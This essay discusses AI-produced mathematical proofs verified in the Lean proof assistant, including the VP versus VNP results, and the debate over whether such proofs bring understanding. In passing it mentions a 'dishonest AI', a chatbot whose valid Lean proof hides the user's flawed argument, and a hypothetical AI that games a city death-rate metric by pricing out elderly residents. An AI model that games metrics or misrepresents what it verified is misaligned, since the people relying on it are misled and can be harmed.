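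In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician imagines getting a letter from a stranger in Erode, the Indian city where the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was born. The letter seems to contain a proof, but checking it would take hours of studying every line. If the stranger had written the proof in a suitable computer language, a program called a proof assistant could check the logic, and the recipient would only need to understand the terms in the theorem.

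### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the proof assistant that OpenAI and Anthropic use for many of their mathematical results. This is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b k m : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * k) (hb : b = 2 * m) :
    a + b = 2 * (k + m) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines state that if *a* is twice *k* and *b* is twice *m*, then *a* + *b* is twice *k* + *m*, where all four are whole numbers from zero upwards. The last line proves this by replacing *a* with 2*k* and *b* with 2*m*, then multiplying out the bracket, which leaves 2*k* + 2*m* on both sides. If you delete "hb" from that line, *b* remains on the left, and Lean reports that the proof is unfinished.

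A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already checked. The AI can search for the steps in any way, with thousands of failed attempts, because the kernel checks only the finished proof. The asker doesn't have to trust the AI. A lazy or dishonest AI might fail to produce a proof, but a kernel that works properly won't accept a proof of a false theorem.

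Lean also lets people write "sorry" in place of a proof they don't yet have and carry on, as *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains. Mathematicians could therefore state the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the prime numbers, and work out its consequences in Lean before anyone had proved it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge got Anthropic's models to prove a more general version in 17.4 million lines of Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading the proof at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. A computer can search it for "sorry" and for any extra assumptions much more quickly.

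### What people still have to check

The kernel can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Suppose a shopkeeper wants to prove that the shop's income minus its costs is never below zero. This is false for many shops. But if the shopkeeper enters both amounts as Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, Lean will accept a proof, because 3 − 5 comes out as 0. A theorem can also be correct but empty if its assumptions contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction.

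Somebody has to read the final statement and every definition it depends on. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch worries that Lean may verify a different theorem from the one intended. He also expects people to find bugs in Lean, but he doesn't think they are the issue.

This may already have happened. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long a standard logic puzzle must take to solve. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the theorem OpenAI checked in Lean was weaker than the one it announced. Anthropic reports in its paper that AI models compared its Lean proof with the printed one. Lean's kernel can't make that comparison, so the comparison is a poor step to leave entirely to the AI.

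A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a correct theorem with a bad proof. The theorem says that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The bad proof factorises this as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong, since at *x* = 0 it gives −1 and *p*(0) is 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the right factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and produced a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might think their own argument was sound.

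They found something similar in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The written paper bounds one quantity using four extra derivatives of another, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. The theorem Lean checked is still correct, but someone who used the four-derivative bound in their own work would be relying on a step Lean had not checked.

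Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving all the ambiguities is harder than problems already known to be ones that no program can solve. This limit applies to translating all texts, so it doesn't stop a specialist from reading a particular statement and deciding that it is the right one.

### Permanents and determinants

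The VP versus VNP problem suits this kind of request well, because Leslie Valiant had stated it precisely in 1979. It concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers, such as

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 4 & 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

There are six ways to choose one number from each row without using any column twice. Multiplying the three numbers in each choice gives 45, 84, 96, 105, 72 and 48. The *permanent* is the sum of these products, 450. The *determinant* adds the first three and subtracts the last three, which gives 0. The example comes from *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026).

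A table with 20 rows has more than two quintillion of these products. A shortcut gives the determinant of such a table in only a few thousand steps, but nobody has found anything comparable for the permanent. With the fastest known methods, the work roughly doubles with every row added, so a table with 30 rows takes about a thousand times as much work as one with 20.

Valiant asked whether the permanent has an efficient method that uses only addition and multiplication and can reuse earlier results. A method is efficient if, for a matrix with *n* rows, the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³ or *n*¹⁰⁰. Roughly speaking, VP contains the formulas that have an efficient method, including the determinant, and VNP contains everything in VP as well as the permanent. Valiant conjectured that the permanent is not in VP, which would make the two classes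 different.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another a few hours later. An internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude found the first proof, wrote a 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean code, according to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*.

For large tables, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications must be at least

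$$2^{c(\log_2 n)^{4/3}} = n^{\,c(\log_2 n)^{1/3}}$$

where *n* is the number of rows and *c* is a positive constant. The right-hand side shows why this settles the conjecture. The power of *n* keeps rising as *n* grows, so it eventually passes 3, 100 or any other fixed power. It rises very slowly, though. If *c* were 1, the power would be 2 for a table with 256 rows and would not reach 3 until the table had about 134 million.

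Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds are far below the factor of 2 for the best known methods, so we still don't know how hard the permanent is to compute.

The proofs do not settle P versus NP, the more famous question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. A computer can manipulate the individual bits of a number, which might allow shortcuts that adding and multiplying do not. Aaronson raised his confidence that P and NP differ from 95 to 96 per cent. Lance Fortnow, who wrote a popular book on the problem, says in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. The post is on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Gasarch.

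### Explaining the proofs

Lean checked Anthropic's proof before any mathematician did. In the past, specialists studied a proof first, sometimes for months, and came to believe it as they came to understand it. Aaronson says the Lean check gives considerably more certainty than a journal normally requires.

The first explanations came within a day. Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that Anthropic's argument splits into two cases. One uses the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent rows it has. The other uses diagonalization, the method Georg Cantor used to show that no list can contain every infinite decimal. You write down a decimal that differs from the first one on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so it can't be on the list. Aaronson, who said he had understood only a little so far, thought the two companies' proofs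 used similar techniques.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, explained the result for general readers on 3 December. All three accounts explain what the proofs establish more clearly than why it is true. Fortnow could not say what the result means for Geometric Complexity Theory, a long research programme that set out to separate the permanent from the determinant using advanced geometry. Anthropic's proof uses almost none of that geometry. The programme may have been a detour, or it may still be a good route to P versus NP. Someone who understood the proof well might be able to tell which, but the Lean code doesn't show it.

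Understanding an AI's proof can take a lot of work. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, found the paper impossible to read without AI, though she had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Its citations were often irrelevant, and claims she needed were scattered throughout, so she had one of OpenAI's models put them together.

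Moshkovitz then spent nearly all her time for several weeks on the proof, working with Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, and other specialists. By the end of October she was giving talks on it, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *Podcast about the Topic*. She had identified the main new idea, a way of encoding information, and some smaller tricks that are interesting in their own right. She planned a two-hour talk in Austin, with the first hour for background.

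This is encouraging for anyone who worries that people cannot follow an AI's work at all. But it took several experts, and at least one had spent many years on the same problem. OpenAI released all 372 results on the same day. If each needed four specialists for three weeks, the total would be about 86 years of work.

### What the request left out

The best-known complaint about this, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), appeared in September 2026, before most of these results. It contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

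They argue that famous problems have served as landmarks. A solution was a sure sign of new insight, because people could hardly solve such a problem without understanding something new, just as the spider could once eat every fly it caught. Other mathematicians would then discuss the insight, simplify it and ideally put it into textbooks. An AI can now produce a solution that teaches its readers little. For example, Lean could check the Unique Games paper, but a leading expert struggled to read it.

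The declaration also describes problems that better writing would not fix. Supervisors often give students problems to develop their skills, and the exercise loses some of its purpose if an AI can do it first. An idea from an AI also needs mathematicians who are willing to develop it and connect it with what others know. The medallists fear that very many true-or-false answers could stifle new ideas. They give no measurements of this, and it is probably too early for any.

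OpenAI separates the two tasks. Its October 2026 statement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data". To turn this data into understanding, OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to study three new results. It also took the experts' advice on how to release the results.

There is a reasonable case for this. A telescope can produce images faster than astronomers interpret them, and few astronomers would want it to slow down. Once the proofs are public, people can study the ones they find interesting and use the rest as established facts. Aaronson expects that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 papers, they could do many new things with them, some of practical value. Because anyone is free to try to solve open problems, he also rejects the view that companies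 should leave them alone.

However, this arrangement relies on other people to do much of the interpreting. Novaknown reports that the three academics running the human review of the Exponential Time Hypothesis result took no payment. That may protect their independence, but it also means volunteers are supplying what the request left out.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, answers the declaration by pointing out that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully understood. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the aim, but notes that universities have long rewarded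 people for publishing as much as possible. He says it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

Doğan's reply helps explain why the request was incomplete. Mathematicians themselves had been using published proofs to measure understanding, which worked well enough while people had to write the proofs.

### Asking for an explanation too

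A group of theoretical computer science faculty suggests that university departments directly test how well job candidates understand their own work, Fortnow reports on Computational Complexity. Departments would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and might ask the candidate to explain them at a blackboard.

Many papers already include a note disclosing how the authors used AI. Fortnow doubts that departments could rely on these notes, because people would word them carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once jobs depended on them. An explanation at a blackboard would be much harder to fake, because the examiners could ask any question. But it would probably take hours per candidate, which is practical for a shortlist of five but not for every applicant.

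Another remedy is for the people who request a proof to explain it before they publish. On the day of the VP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas, and that they had then verified the argument and worked to simplify it.

Fortnow is not sure many people will want such explanations. In a dialogue on the blog, he says people mostly read proofs to learn techniques for new theorems, and that they could now ask ChatGPT to adapt the old proof instead. Gasarch replies that he reads proofs for his own enlightenment, just as he recently read a history of American-Russian relations without planning to write a paper on it. If most mathematicians come to agree with Fortnow, fewer will explain an AI's proof unless a conference or employer asks them to.

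### Could a city ask for better health?

Suppose a mayor asks an AI to "improve this city's health" and leaves the method open, as mathematicians do. The mayor first needs a measure, such as the death rate. If the city has a million residents and 9,000 deaths a year, the rate is 9 per 1,000 people. The AI recommends a redevelopment that raises rents, and 40,000 elderly residents, of whom about 2,000 would have died each year, move away. The city now has 7,000 deaths a year among 960,000 people, so the rate falls to about 7.3 even though nobody is healthier.

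The mayor could close this loophole by using an age-adjusted rate, as public health researchers do. That rate would still leave out arthritis, deafness and back pain, which make many people miserable but rarely kill them. Valiant could define everything his conjecture depends on in a few pages, but "health" has no such definition, and residents may disagree about how much a year of life is worth compared with a year without pain.

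Even with a perfect measure, the mayor could not check the result in time. Lean can reject a bad proof within hours, before anyone uses it, and the failure wastes only some computing time. A ban on smoking may take decades to show its full effect on lung cancer. A bad health policy harms people, some of them permanently, before the city finds out that it is bad.

Mathematicians can also leave the method open because looking for a proof changes almost nothing outside the computer, even if an AI makes ten million failed attempts at VP versus VNP. The method matters a great deal to the mayor. An AI might cut deaths by banning cars, closing bars or confining people to their homes during every flu season, and residents could reasonably object to any of these even if it worked.

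The mayor can still make some requests much as mathematicians do. "Find sites for eight clinics so that everyone lives within a 20-minute walk of one" is an outcome request, and anyone with a good map can check the answer before building starts. City officials could do this even if none of them understood how the AI chose the sites. But they couldn't learn from the map whether a shorter walk will make people healthier, or whether the city needs nurses more than clinics.
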